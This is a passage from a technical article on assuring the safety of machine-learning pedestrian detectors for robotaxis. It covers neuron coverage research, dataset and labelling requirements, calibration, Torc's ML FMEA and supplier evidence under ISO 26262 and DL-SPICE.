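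Salay and colleagues also advised ISO to state the intent of each technique, for example by asking for accepted ways to make an implementation clearer instead of a particular rule about variable names. UL 4600, which prescribes no technology, is closer to that approach. Their advice to allow machine learning only inside components has had less success. They objected to end-to-end networks because retraining can rearrange the internal structure arbitrarily and leave no stable units to assess, but Wayve and Tesla now use such networks for their driving systems. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* reports that ISO also plans to address machine learning in the third edition of ISO 26262.

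### Structural coverage, from branches to neurons

Structural coverage testing illustrates how to use the five questions. Engineers use it to find the parts of a program that their tests have never run. Suppose the braking code contains the rule "if the object is close and the car is moving, brake". Full statement coverage requires the tests to run every instruction. Full branch coverage requires them to include both a case in which the car brakes and one in which it does not. Full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires them to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests here: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true.

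If no test reaches a branch, either a test is missing or the program contains functionality nobody asked for. If coverage is too low, ISO 26262 lets the team add tests or give a rationale.

The program that runs a neural network is mostly a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. One daytime photograph exercises nearly all of it, so a thousand photographs taken at dusk add almost nothing to code coverage. Coverage can therefore reach 100% even if nobody has tested the detector at dusk. In its original form, measuring code coverage fails the first question for all four kinds of component, but it still works for the ordinary code around the network, such as the code that turns detections into a braking request.

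Salay and Czarnecki kept the purpose and allowed equivalent measures for networks, on condition that any added tests meet the dataset requirements. The best-known equivalent is neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron is one of the small computing units that make up a network, and the number it produces for a given image is its activation. Engineers choose a threshold t and calculate:

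neuron coverage = neurons whose activation exceeds t for at least one test input / all neurons

A neuron coverage figure means very little without its threshold, the activation a neuron must exceed to count as covered. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network of six neurons. In the same test, four neurons exceed a threshold of 0, giving 67% coverage, but only one exceeds 0.75, giving 17%. Pei and colleagues found that, with the threshold at 0.75, the 10,000 MNIST test images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

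Many variants have followed. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage and evaluates a version of MC/DC for networks. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) discusses other kinds of coverage, including some that track activity along paths through several layers.

The variants of neuron coverage differ in the access they need. Basic neuron coverage needs test images and a way to read the activations, which usually means having the weights. Another variant divides each neuron's normal range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) defines that range by running the training data through the network, so this variant also needs the training data.

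| Position | Can the developer measure neuron coverage? | Could another party do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Own component | Yes, including variants that use training data | No need |
| Commissioned component | If the contract provides the weights; some variants also need the data | The supplier, to the developer's instructions |
| Finished component | No, if the product returns only detections | The supplier, or an assessor whom the supplier admits |
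| General-purpose model | Yes for basic neuron coverage, if the weights are open | The original trainer, for variants that use private training data |

A buyer could not check a supplier's report of "80% neuron coverage" from that figure alone. The buyer would also need the activation threshold, a list of the layers counted and the test images. Without the network's weights, the buyer still could not repeat the measurement, so an independent party with access to them would have to do it. The measurement should use the converted network that runs in the car, because conversion can change the activations.

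In all four positions, the answer to the question about hazards is that neuron coverage has no known link to them. An untested branch in the braking code was written for a purpose, and engineers can usually trace it to a requirement, but an uncovered neuron has no agreed meaning, so nobody can tell whether it affects the detection of a pedestrian in a dark coat. Abbaspour and colleagues show how such a link can be made by attaching a measurable quantity to each AI safety requirement. They use test results to estimate the remaining risk and compare it with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten the requirement and test again. This calculation can use a rate of missed pedestrians but not a percentage of active neurons.

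*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a test set may achieve high neuron coverage because it shares the training set's biases. If the fleet recorded almost nothing after sunset, the network may have learned few features specific to dusk. A test set without dusk scenes could then still activate most of the neurons.

### Whether neuron coverage finds faults

Many studies have examined the question about proof, and most of the results are discouraging. Yan and colleagues studied eight models and three datasets and found that model quality did not rise steadily with coverage. They suggest that the analogy with code is weak. Running a new statement exercises a distinct piece of a program's behaviour, but a network's behaviour may depend on the whole pattern of activations rather than on whether individual neurons are on or off.

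Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea more directly by modifying two standard methods for making adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that cause a network to give a wrong answer, so that they also raised neuron coverage. This produced 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images for eight networks. Two of the networks predict steering angles from a car's front camera and have 82,669 neurons each. Higher coverage correlated strongly with finding more faults in only 2 of 64 results, and the correlation was negative in 33. The images also tended to become less natural as coverage rose, with a negative correlation in 44 of the 64 results. This is a problem for a vehicle developer, because images that no camera would record can't show how a network performs within the ODD.

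Some earlier studies had found that high-coverage testing detected faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) explains that the methods probably found the faults by searching for adversarial examples, regardless of coverage.

Newer measures have not solved the problem. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines Neural Coverage, a leading criterion that measures how widely neuron activations spread. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the larger test set gets a lower score. The criterion's inventors avoid this by ignoring tests that do not raise the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images, the score varied by up to 10.42%.

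Neural Coverage also has no maximum, so it gives engineers no point at which to stop testing. It leaves open what sufficient coverage would mean for a deep network, a question that Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) recorded in *Safely Entering the Deep* from workshops with the Swedish car industry.

Results for larger networks are no better. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria on transformers, the type of network behind large language models and many recent driving models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. Coverage was a better measure of variety, tracking the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance between categories in 30. The experiments used language tasks, so they are indirect evidence about driving.

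Kim and colleagues observe that studies of coverage have concentrated on adversarial examples and hardly examined ordinary inputs that a network gets wrong. Neuron coverage might do better on these inputs, such as a person in a dark coat at dusk, but nobody has shown that it does.

The outcome is therefore to replace neuron coverage in all four positions, even for a developer's own component with full access. A developer who has the weights can still use neuron coverage as a rough check that the test images are not all alike.

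Engineers can replace neuron coverage with coverage of the inputs. Salay and Czarnecki borrow this approach from conventional black-box testing, in which engineers divide the operating conditions into classes and choose tests from their combinations. For example, four levels of light, three distances, three degrees of occlusion and two kinds of clothing make 72 combinations, but twelve well-chosen scenes are enough to include every pair of conditions at least once. Engineers need only the detector's outputs, and every scene comes from the ODD.

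The evidence for it is more encouraging but more limited. Kim and colleagues report that one method of this kind, which learns the relevant input features automatically, correlates strongly with fault detection. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also considers the variety of the test inputs, because coverage criteria may be poor guides to faults in natural images. Testing one scene for each combination of conditions shows only that the engineers have not forgotten a condition. Estimating how often the detector fails under a given combination takes many more scenes.

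### When access has a price

Suppliers can sell partial access. A supplier may provide confidence scores along with the detections, let an assessor inspect the weights on its premises, or release the dusk recordings and keep the rest. A large carmaker can also obtain things that a start-up cannot, and "no access" often means that the supplier refused the price offered.

This objection is fair. The order above works well when access is free, but if the developer would have to pay for access, the questions about hazards and proof should come first, because the developer can answer them mostly by reading. A company that followed the original order might pay for the weights of a sealed detector to measure neuron coverage, and only then discover that the result was of little use.

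The developer can then compare the price of access with the cost of the other outcomes. If the supplier charges more for evidence about dusk than the evening service would earn, ending service at sunset is cheaper. A developer that declines to pay must still replace the evidence, narrow the ODD or refuse the component.

Making use of access to a model's weights also takes skilled staff and computing time. Neural Coverage compares every neuron in a layer with every other, so a layer of 10,000 neurons requires a table of 100 million entries. Borg and colleagues surveyed 49 practitioners, mostly from the car and aerospace industries. Only ten thought their organisations were well prepared to verify and validate systems based on machine learning, and none considered themselves experts in it. The survey is several years old and the numbers have probably improved, but a company without such experts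 gains little from having the weights.

### When a practice can be applied but shows little

The other objection is that engineers can carry out many practices that reveal almost nothing. The Waterloo scores do not address this, since 0.97 for testing means that engineers can perform nearly all the tests, not that the tests find the faults. The question about proof is meant to exclude such practices, but applied strictly it would exclude too much. Researchers disagree even about ordinary code coverage, which ISO 26262 calls for. Yan and colleagues regard its link with software quality as largely established, whereas Harel-Canada and colleagues cite work that found no link between coverage and finding defects.

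It helps to separate practices with evidence against them from practices that nobody has properly studied. There is evidence against neuron coverage, at least as a guide to adversarial faults, so a developer should not base a safety claim on it. An unstudied practice may still be worth trying if it needs few resources, because any real fault it finds is useful, but the result is hard to interpret if it finds none.

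Suppose engineers think there is a 20% chance that a detector has a serious flaw at dusk. They apply a practice that catches nine out of ten such flaws and never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing. The chance of a flaw falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.80), or about 2.4%. If the practice catches only one flaw in ten, the chance falls only to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.80), or about 18%. When nobody knows the catch rate, the safety case should not count the clean result as evidence, and the claim that the detector has no serious flaw at dusk needs support from other tests.

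## Practices that require control of the training data and the training procedure

External tests can reveal that a pedestrian detector fails at dusk, but correcting the fault usually requires changing the training data or the training procedure. The buyer of a finished component cannot make those changes, although any developer can carry out parts of several of these practices.

### From a hazard to a dataset requirement

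*PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, recounts an example from ISO 21448, the standard on *safety of the intended functionality*, in which detection software ignores a skateboarder because they move faster than the walking pedestrians in the training data. A robotaxi with this flaw may not brake. Its training data therefore needs to include skateboarders, and someone has to decide how many, in what light and at what distance.

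*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) describes the dataset safety lifecycle that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends. The team writes the dataset requirements, designs the dataset (including the mix of real, simulated and altered recordings), and then collects and labels the data. Next, it verifies that the data meet the requirements and validates that they serve their purpose in realistic scenarios. The team then maintains the dataset as roads and requirements change. A dataset can pass verification but fail validation if, for example, it contains the 50 skateboarders that the requirements specify, but 50 is far too few.

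Engineers carry out dataset safety analysis alongside the first three of these phases. They look for possible deficiencies in the data and work out how each would affect the vehicle. One method the Qualcomm team describes, HAZOP, uses guide words to prompt this search. For the skateboarder, engineers might use "no" to find that there are no recordings from unlit streets, "less" to find that there are fewer at night than by day, and "wrong" to find that some skateboarders are labelled as cyclists. In fault tree analysis, they start from the missed skateboarder and work back to such causes. Each finding leads to a new or stricter requirement.

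Some requirements depend on the camera. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a dataset from the thermal-sensor maker Lynred, calculates how small a pedestrian may appear in the image when the vehicle must detect them to brake in an emergency. A child about 100 cm tall appears 16.5 pixels high with one Lynred sensor and 23.3 with another, so a developer cannot reuse such a figure unchanged from a dataset recorded with different equipment.

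This work produces the documented link between hazards and data that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for. Any developer can write the requirements, but showing that the data meet them requires access to the training data.

### How many skateboarders at night

Abbaspour and colleagues give sample requirements, such as at least 2,200 frames of real-world test data and at least 10,000 fully labelled images for training and validation. They do not derive either figure, though reviewers are supposed to check that 10,000 is statistically adequate for the ODD. Another requirement limits the occlusion of labelled pedestrians to 70%. For the robotaxi, that limit would exclude the first frames of a person emerging from between two vans, when the car has the most time to brake.

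The safety team can instead derive the camera detector's allowed miss rate from the risk it accepts. The inputs in this example are invented, but the calculation is standard. Suppose the team accepts that the car fails to react to one in 10,000 skateboarders who cross its path at night, and a separate lidar obstacle detector misses one in 100. If the two detectors fail independently, the camera detector is also allowed to miss one in 100. The team counts an encounter as a miss if the detector has not recognised the skateboarder within three frames.

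If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of no misses in n independent encounters would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. The test set therefore needs 299 night-time encounters, all detected, to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. Allowing one miss raises the number to 473.

Counting frames instead of encounters overstates how much distinct data a set contains. At ten frames a second, a three-second encounter produces 30 nearly identical images, so 299 encounters yield about 9,000 images. A set of 2,200 frames would hold only about 73 such encounters, even if every frame showed a skateboarder at night.

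Allowing one miss is often worth recording the extra encounters. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, would still fail the 299-encounter test, which allows no misses, about one time in four. It would fail the 473-encounter test, which allows one, only about one time in twelve. The required number of encounters also grows if the claim has to hold separately for different conditions. Testing lit and unlit streets separately would double it. If heavy rain blinds the camera and the lidar together, the two detectors do not fail independently, and a 1% miss rate is too lenient.

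No comparable formula gives the required size of the training set. Engineers usually estimate it by training on increasingly large portions of the data and measuring the miss rate each time. If the miss rate falls from 8% with 250 encounters to 4% with 1,000, and each further fourfold increase halves it again, reaching 1% takes 16,000 encounters. The miss rate may level off before it reaches 1%.

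Even the test set is slow to collect. If a car meets one skateboarder per 200 hours of night driving, 299 encounters take about 60,000 hours, so teams stage scenes with volunteers or simulate them. A buyer can also build a test set of 299 encounters this way, but it cannot add 16,000 encounters to the supplier's training set.

### Sampling for coverage of the ODD

Public datasets cover night-time conditions better for some tasks than for others. For detecting pedestrians, NightOwls has 128,000 training images taken at night and dawn, according to *Nighttime Pedestrian Detection Based on Fore-Background Contrast Learning* (2024). For predicting whether a pedestrian will cross, *NightSteps* (2026) reports that only 3 of the 347 clips in JAAD, and none in PIE, show night-time. A developer relying on these datasets might have a detector that can find a pedestrian in a dark coat at night, but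 a prediction model trained on almost no such cases.

Counting each condition separately can hide a gap, because a dataset may contain many samples with rain and many with darkness but none with both. Paterson and colleagues therefore require samples for every viable combination of six conditions in their stop-sign example: rain, fog, glare angle, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The levels of these conditions give up to 1,728 combinations before the team removes impossible ones. In the example, the team counts the samples, finds too few with heavy rain, and adds synthetic ones.

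It also helps to plan the recording drives, which Abbaspour and colleagues describe as choosing routes that fill the most gaps in the data over the fewest kilometres. They also suggest simulating situations known to cause errors, such as shadows that a network mistakes for obstacles, and adding those scenes to the test data. The results don't show how the network handles real shadows until engineers have compared some of the simulated shadows with real ones.

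To balance the classes, the York example requires equal numbers of each road sign, but some wildlife warnings are so rare that the team merges them into one class. The detector then cannot tell those signs apart, which is harmless only if the car responds to all of them in the same way.

Sampling produces a table of conditions and counts that an assessor can compare with the operational design domain (ODD). Without that table, a buyer has to look for gaps by testing one combination of conditions at a time.

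### Label quality

The definition of a pedestrian varies between datasets. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out that the Caltech pedestrian dataset includes somebody walking in an enclosed corridor above the street, and that some other benchmarks count riders as pedestrians. A team that merges two such datasets trains the network on two different definitions. Written instructions and training for labelers reduce this problem. Paterson and colleagues, for example, require each box to enclose the whole stop sign even when part of it is hidden, and they check a random sample.

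An automatic check can quickly find missing labels. In one of the Qualcomm team's test cases, a dataset of 11,000 images fails because only 9,500 have labels. Finding wrong labels is harder. If a reviewer relabels 500 randomly chosen objects and disagrees with 10 of the original labels, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 3.7%.

The label error rate is a poor measure of safety unless engineers also look at the pattern of errors. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out during training. But if the labellers always leave out skateboarders, the network learns to treat skateboarders as background. If the same people label the test set, the detector will also score well for ignoring skateboarders. Someone outside the labelling team should therefore review the labels, including extra samples of rare road users.

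Software now does much of the labelling. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a 33–36% reduction in manual effort from the segmentation model SAM2, with accuracy close to that of people. They warn that errors in automatic labels are unpredictable and slow for people to review, and use two other models to flag suspicious labels. Two models trained on similar images may fail on the same cases, so it is still worth having people check a sample of the labels.

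The evidence about the labels consists of the labeling instructions, the reviewers' corrections and the error rates for each class. A buyer who sees only detections cannot inspect this evidence. The buyer can label its own test images under its own definition of a pedestrian, which will expose a mismatch but not show whether the training labels caused it.

### Keeping training and test data apart

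Test results are misleading if the test data resemble the training data too closely, a problem called leakage. Removing duplicate frames is a first step. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a method that computes a compact fingerprint of each image and uses it to look for near matches between the training and test sets. Its developers tried it on the driving datasets Cirrus and KITTI.

Images can also differ in every pixel and still show the same street. The Qualcomm team summarises an experiment on online mapping, in which a network maps the lanes and kerbs around the car from its sensor data. Two widely used datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, often include the same places in their training, validation and test sets. When the experimenters divided the data again so that these sets had no locations in common, performance dropped significantly, because the original scores had partly measured how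 well the networks had memorised streets. The result also cast doubt on earlier conclusions about which designs worked best.

An average miss rate can hide a detector's weaker performance on streets that were not in its training data. Suppose 800 of 1,000 test encounters come from streets in the training data, and the detector misses 1% of those but 6% of the 200 on new streets. The overall miss rate is 2%, but the rate to expect when the robotaxi service opens in a new district is 6%.

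Engineers prevent leakage between training and test data by assigning all recordings from the same drive or district to one set before anyone trains a model. They keep the assignment rule, the list of locations and the results of the search for duplicates as evidence. A buyer cannot rule out that a supplier trained on a public test set, so it should test on recordings it made itself and never published. Separating training and test data is therefore one of the easier practices for a buyer to reproduce without controlling the training.

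### Architecture and loss

Developers choose a network partly by precedent. In the York example, the team picks YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, because others have already used it for driving, and records its known weaknesses in a development log. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) suggests splitting a large task among smaller networks, because each network's job is easier to specify, whereas end-to-end designs give the whole task to one network.

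A loss function that weights every example equally gives rare road users little influence on training. If the training set contains 10,000 pedestrians and 100 skateboarders, and the network makes similar errors on both, skateboarders contribute about 1% of the loss, so the network can perform badly on them and still have a low total loss. Multiplying their loss by ten raises their share to about 9%. Too large a multiplier makes the network more likely to memorise those 100 skateboarders.

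The team must then choose among the trained candidates. Paterson and colleagues recommend one that no other candidate beats on both missed signs and false alarms. The acceptable balance between the two depends on the rest of the vehicle. Their example allows a false stop sign detection in fewer than 1% of frames, which at ten frames a second could still mean nearly one every ten seconds. The software that decides when to stop therefore needs to require detections in several frames.

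The evidence is the development log, which should also list the options the team rejected. A buyer can adjust only the balance between misses and false alarms, and only if the component outputs its scores. Lowering the detection threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, whereas retraining with a different loss function could reduce both.

### Training for robustness

A robust network keeps working when its inputs differ somewhat from the training data. Mohseni and colleagues point out that the error rate on the road can exceed the error rate on the test set, and robust training is meant to narrow that gap. The usual method is augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as noisier or darker ones. A darkened photograph taken at noon still has noon shadows and lacks headlight glare, so such images can supplement recordings made at dusk but cannot replace them.

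Adversarial training looks for the most harmful small change to each image and trains the network to withstand it:

minimise over w: Σ max L(w, x + δ, y), with |δ| ≤ ε

Here w stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its label and δ for the change, which has size at most ε. Searching for δ slows training, and accuracy on unaltered images often falls. Mohseni and colleagues treat deliberate manipulation of images as a security problem, separate from safety. Paterson and colleagues add that robustness to tiny changes in pixels may not correspond to anything that happens on a road.

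Fog is a more meaningful disturbance. The York team describes how engineers can add increasing amounts of it to find the level at which the detector no longer meets its requirement. In their illustration, the score drops below the required 0.90 once the fog level exceeds 0.5. The engineers then have to argue that fog in the ODD stays below that level.

The main evidence is the resulting curve and a list of the alterations used in training. A buyer can produce the same curve by feeding foggy images to a finished component. If the limit is too low, the buyer can restrict the ODD but cannot retrain the detector to tolerate more fog.

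### Calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. About 80% of the objects it reports with a score of 0.8 should be real. Mohseni and colleagues explain that neural networks tend to be overconfident. The planner may then rely on a doubtful detection or a wrong class.

Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the network's raw outputs by a number T before converting them into probabilities. Engineers choose the T that makes the scores best match the observed frequencies in validation data. For a yes-or-no decision, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a raw output of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. With T = 2, this becomes 1.47, and the score falls to 0.81. Temperature scaling does not change how the detections rank by score, so it does not help the network detect people it missed.

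A single temperature T can also be wrong for some conditions. If 90% of the validation data comes from daytime, T will mostly suit daytime, and confidence scores at night may remain too high. Engineers should compare scores with outcomes separately for dusk, rain and rare road users, and keep those comparisons as evidence. Mohseni and colleagues warn that networks can still be confidently wrong when the inputs no longer resemble the training data.

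Uncertainty estimation depends less on control of the training than any other practice in this section. Temperature scaling needs labelled recordings and the component's scores, and for a yes-or-no decision engineers can calculate the raw output from the score. They cannot calibrate a sealed camera that reports only "pedestrian", because it provides no score. Methods that build better uncertainty estimates into the model, such as training several networks and comparing their answers, still require control of the training.

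### Managing repeated training runs

Two runs on the same data usually produce different networks, because training involves random choices. Teams therefore record the versions of the data and code, the settings and the random starting point for each run. Without these records, they cannot tell whether a new detector misses more skateboarders because the labels changed or by chance.

Reusing the same test data across repeated runs also makes the results less reliable. Suppose a team trains 20 detectors, all with a true miss rate of 2%, and tests each on the same 500 encounters. If their errors are independent, the best-scoring detector will miss about five, for a measured miss rate of about 1%. The separate verification set in AMLAS guards against this. When the team adds test scenes that exposed faults to the training data, it also has to remove them from the test set and replace them.

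Some failures require changing the requirements as well as the model. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes a process in which engineers treat each failure as a counterexample to a requirement and use it to refine the requirements and add mitigations. The paper's example is a simulated automatic braking system.

Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers, mostly from the Swedish car industry. The paper describes backlogs that build up because teams update software faster than they can revalidate it, and written requirements that no longer match what the networks do. Engineers also have to recalibrate the software that combines the sensors when a new camera or lidar is introduced, and projects sometimes postpone this. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems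 are, but they give a reason to ask for the log of the training run that produced the delivered model, rather than a general description of the process.

A buyer usually receives one network and no history of the others. The buyer can still run the same private test set on every version it receives and investigate any encounter that the old version detected but the new one missed.

### Torc's failure analysis of the training pipeline

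Torc, which develops self-driving trucks, has published a method that covers all these steps together. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, presented in April 2025, adapt failure mode and effects analysis, a technique that carmakers have long used on production lines. They treat training as a production process and the trained model as its product. For each step, the team lists what could go wrong, the causes and the countermeasures. The method comes with an open template that already contains many entries, including these:

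| Step | Possible failure | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | Requests leave out necessary data | Define the problem clearly |
| 2. Collect data | Recordings are incomplete | Sample varied and rare scenes |
| 3. Ingest data | Imported data have gaps or errors | Automate the import |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt data reach training | Check the format automatically |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values adds bias | Standardise data cleaning |
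| 6. Train model | Model memorises its training data | Compare results across subsets of the data |
| 7. Tune model | Poor settings reduce performance | Search the settings systematically |
| 8. Analyze model | Team relies on a single metric | Use several metrics |
| 9. Deploy model | Falling performance goes unnoticed | Keep logs and set alerts |
| 10. Validate model | Test data derive from training data | Collect an independent set |
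| 11. Analyze model feedback | Drift goes undetected | Monitor for drift |

The team scores each failure for severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. A high detection score means the failure is hard to detect. The severity score has to come from the analysis of the whole vehicle, as Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025) explains, because the training team cannot judge from its own data how much harm a missed object would do.

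At the same event, they described a failure for which better training data would have been the wrong countermeasure. Engineers often prescribe better data when safety analysis finds a situation that the vehicle handles badly, but the cause may be systematic labelling errors in data that is otherwise adequate.

In the skateboarder example, the car brakes late because its detector misses people on skateboards at night. The recordings contain enough of them, but the labelling instructions omitted skateboards and most labellers drew no box. Adding recordings labelled under the same instructions would reinforce the error. Suppose the team scores severity at 9, occurrence at 4, and detection at 8 because the test set has the same omission, giving a risk priority number of 288. The team rewrites the instructions, relabels the images and has an outside reviewer check a sample of every rare class,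 then retrains the detector and tests it again. If occurrence falls to 2 and detection to 3, the risk priority number falls to 54. Severity stays at 9 because a collision would be just as serious.

Multiplying the scores can also mislead. Scores of 3 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 3 for detection give the same product, 54, although the worst outcome is far milder, so teams should look at high severity scores separately.

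Some of the paper's countermeasures do not fit their failures well. For example, its countermeasure for choosing the wrong algorithm is an automated search for better settings, which cannot make an unsuitable algorithm suitable. The presenters gave better advice at the event, including comparing two or three kinds of model on the same data. The template is more useful as a reminder of what can go wrong than as a list of remedies.

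The 2025 pipeline also had no separate step for labelling, which produces the correct answers a model learns from. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) added one, along with an opening step for hazard analysis. It also introduced scoring criteria for machine learning, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous. The original paper was conceptual, whereas this one reports applications to automated vehicles and humanoid robots.

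The method assumes that a good process yields a good model. That is plausible for many ordinary mistakes, but a team can complete every row of the template and still train a detector with an unknown weakness. Torc's presenters described the method as one part of a safety case, alongside tests of the finished model. The completed analysis shows an assessor which failures the team considered and what it did about them. A buyer cannot complete the first seven steps for somebody else's component but can carry out much of the last four.

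### What fine-tuning gives back

A developer that buys a model with its weights and the right to change them can fine-tune the model on its own recordings. The developer controls the data requirements, labels, loss and records for that additional training. If the detector misses skateboarders at night, the developer can record several thousand such encounters, label them under its own definition and fine-tune the detector on them. This takes far less data than training a detector from scratch.

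Fine-tuning can worsen a network's performance in conditions it already handled well. Suppose it cuts misses at dusk from 6% to 2% but raises daytime misses from 0.5% to 1%. If nine out of ten encounters happen by day and the rest at dusk, the overall miss rate rises slightly, from 1.05% to 1.1%. Engineers usually prevent such losses by mixing some of the original training data with the new data, but a buyer often does not have the original data. The developer therefore has to test the whole ODD again, including the conditions it did not mean to change.

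How much fine-tuning can repair depends on which weights it changes. To save time and data, developers often freeze most of the network and train only the last layers. Those layers can use only the information that the earlier layers output. If the earlier layers discard the faint outline of a dark coat, the last layers cannot recover it. Training all the weights removes this limit but needs more data and makes the network more likely to lose abilities it learned before fine-tuning.

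The York team justifies reusing a truck's network for its stop-sign detector by arguing that the driving scenes are similar, so the old weights should be close to the ones it needs. That is a good reason to expect faster training, but the original data and labels remain unknown. The team therefore cannot tell whether the first trainer labelled people consistently, recorded enough data at night or included images that the team now uses for testing.

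Faults from the original training can therefore remain in situations that the new data do not cover. A developer that adds examples of skateboarders may not think to add people in wheelchairs, whom the original labellers might also have left out. Deliberate faults are even harder to find. Torc's presenters mentioned that somebody might deliberately label images incorrectly to cause unexpected behaviour. If that happened before the sale and the behaviour appears only with a particular sign or pattern, ordinary test drives may never trigger it, and the developer has no original labels to inspect.

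## Getting evidence about training from a supplier

A vehicle developer that cannot see a detector's training data can ask the supplier to do the safety work that requires the data and provide evidence of it. Carmakers already divide work this way for brakes and electronics, and ISO 26262 has rules for doing so. For a learned component, the two companies have to extend those rules to the training data and procedure.

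### How the car industry divides safety work

When a carmaker and a supplier develop a part together, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018) requires them to comply with the standard jointly. They use a development interface agreement to record who does what. The same rules apply between the supplier and its own subcontractors.

*Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* (Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, 2018) lists what the agreement has to settle for each document. This includes who writes it, when the other company gets it, and whether it is shared in full or in a short version. The companies must also settle whether the carmaker receives a copy or may only read the document at the supplier's site, and whether the carmaker approves it, reviews it in full or spot-checks it. Frese, a Ford engineer, and his colleagues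 suggest also naming the documents the supplier will not share. A developer would then know before signing if, for example, it will not see the labelling instructions.

The carmaker also assesses the supplier's work. Frese and colleagues advise assessors to read engineering documents instead of relying on presentations about the process. The assessors can compare each of the carmaker's technical safety requirements with the supplier's version of it, then spot-check how the supplier implemented some of them.

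A standard agreement will still leave out most of what matters about a pedestrian detector. ISO excludes "nominal performance" from Part 8, so an agreement that lists only the documents ISO 26262 requires doesn't cover recordings at dusk. The rules on interface agreements also exempt off-the-shelf software that somebody has qualified separately, or that the supplier developed as a **safety element out of context**. A buyer will therefore normally have an agreement for a component it commissions, but often not for one it buys finished.

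A safety element out of context is a part that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that the supplier makes justified assumptions about whatever it does not know, such as the integrity level and timing that the vehicle will need. The buyer then has to check these assumptions. The chipmaker Microchip tells its customers that they must verify and fulfil every assumption about how they will use its parts. The engineering company Embitel describes three options if an assumption is false: show that the difference is acceptable for safety, change the vehicle's design, or change the part. If the part is a sealed detector, only the supplier can change it.

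For a detector, the assumptions might be that the camera sits 1.4 metres above the road and the scene has at least 1 lux of light. Engineers can measure both. But a learned component also depends on assumptions that nobody wrote down. A supplier that recorded only in a warm climate may not think to mention that no pedestrian in its data wore a hooded winter coat. To find such gaps, the buyer needs to know what the training data contained.

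### The DL-SPICE template

*DL-SPICE* (Li, Ramesh and Upadhyay, 2023) provides a template for this information. USCAR, the joint research organisation of Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, issued version 3.0 in March 2023. It is modelled on Automotive SPICE, a scheme for assessing how suppliers develop software. DL-SPICE covers deep neural networks for perception and planning in vehicles at Level 2 and above, including networks that a carmaker develops itself.

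| Part | Contents | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name and function | Task, inputs, outputs, sensor | Supplier |
| 2. Requirements | Sensor limits, expected disturbances, performance targets, planned tests | Both |
| 3. Feature context | The vehicle function that uses the output, its ODD and its safety needs | Vehicle maker |
| 4. Development overview | Steps, tools, any existing network used as a starting point | Supplier |
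| 5. Dataset | Sources, cleaning, labelling, statistics, samples | Supplier |
| 6. Model development | Network structure, data split, training settings, loss curves | Supplier |
| 7. Model verification | Results on test data, including blind tests | Supplier, against the vehicle maker's targets |
| 8. Code generation | Conversion for the vehicle's computer | Supplier |
| 9. Code verification | Differences between the converted and original networks | Supplier |
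| 10. Integrated validation | Tests of the complete vehicle function | Both |
| 11. Monitoring after release | Failures on the road and the resulting improvements | Both, led by the vehicle maker |

The vehicle maker may also give the supplier a sample test set with the correct answers. The supplier must provide samples and statistics of its data "if not the full data set". Li and colleagues deliberately kept the template light because the field was immature, and they say only that the supplier "may" provide many of the details. A buyer who needs a particular item should require it in the contract.

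The extract below shows how the two companies might fill in the template for the robotaxi's pedestrian detector. All the entries are invented.

| Part | Vehicle maker | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Requirements | Recognise a pedestrian 25 metres away within three frames, down to 1 lux; miss fewer than 1% of encounters | Agreed for people at least 1 metre tall; no commitment in fog |
| 3. Feature context | Output triggers braking; city streets up to 40 km/h, day and night, rain but no snow; lidar obstacle detector as backup | |
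| 5. Dataset | | 1.2 million labelled frames, 12% at dusk and 10% in rain; software proposed labels and people corrected them; 500 samples attached |
| 6. Model development | | Started from a network trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs; best of 14 training runs |
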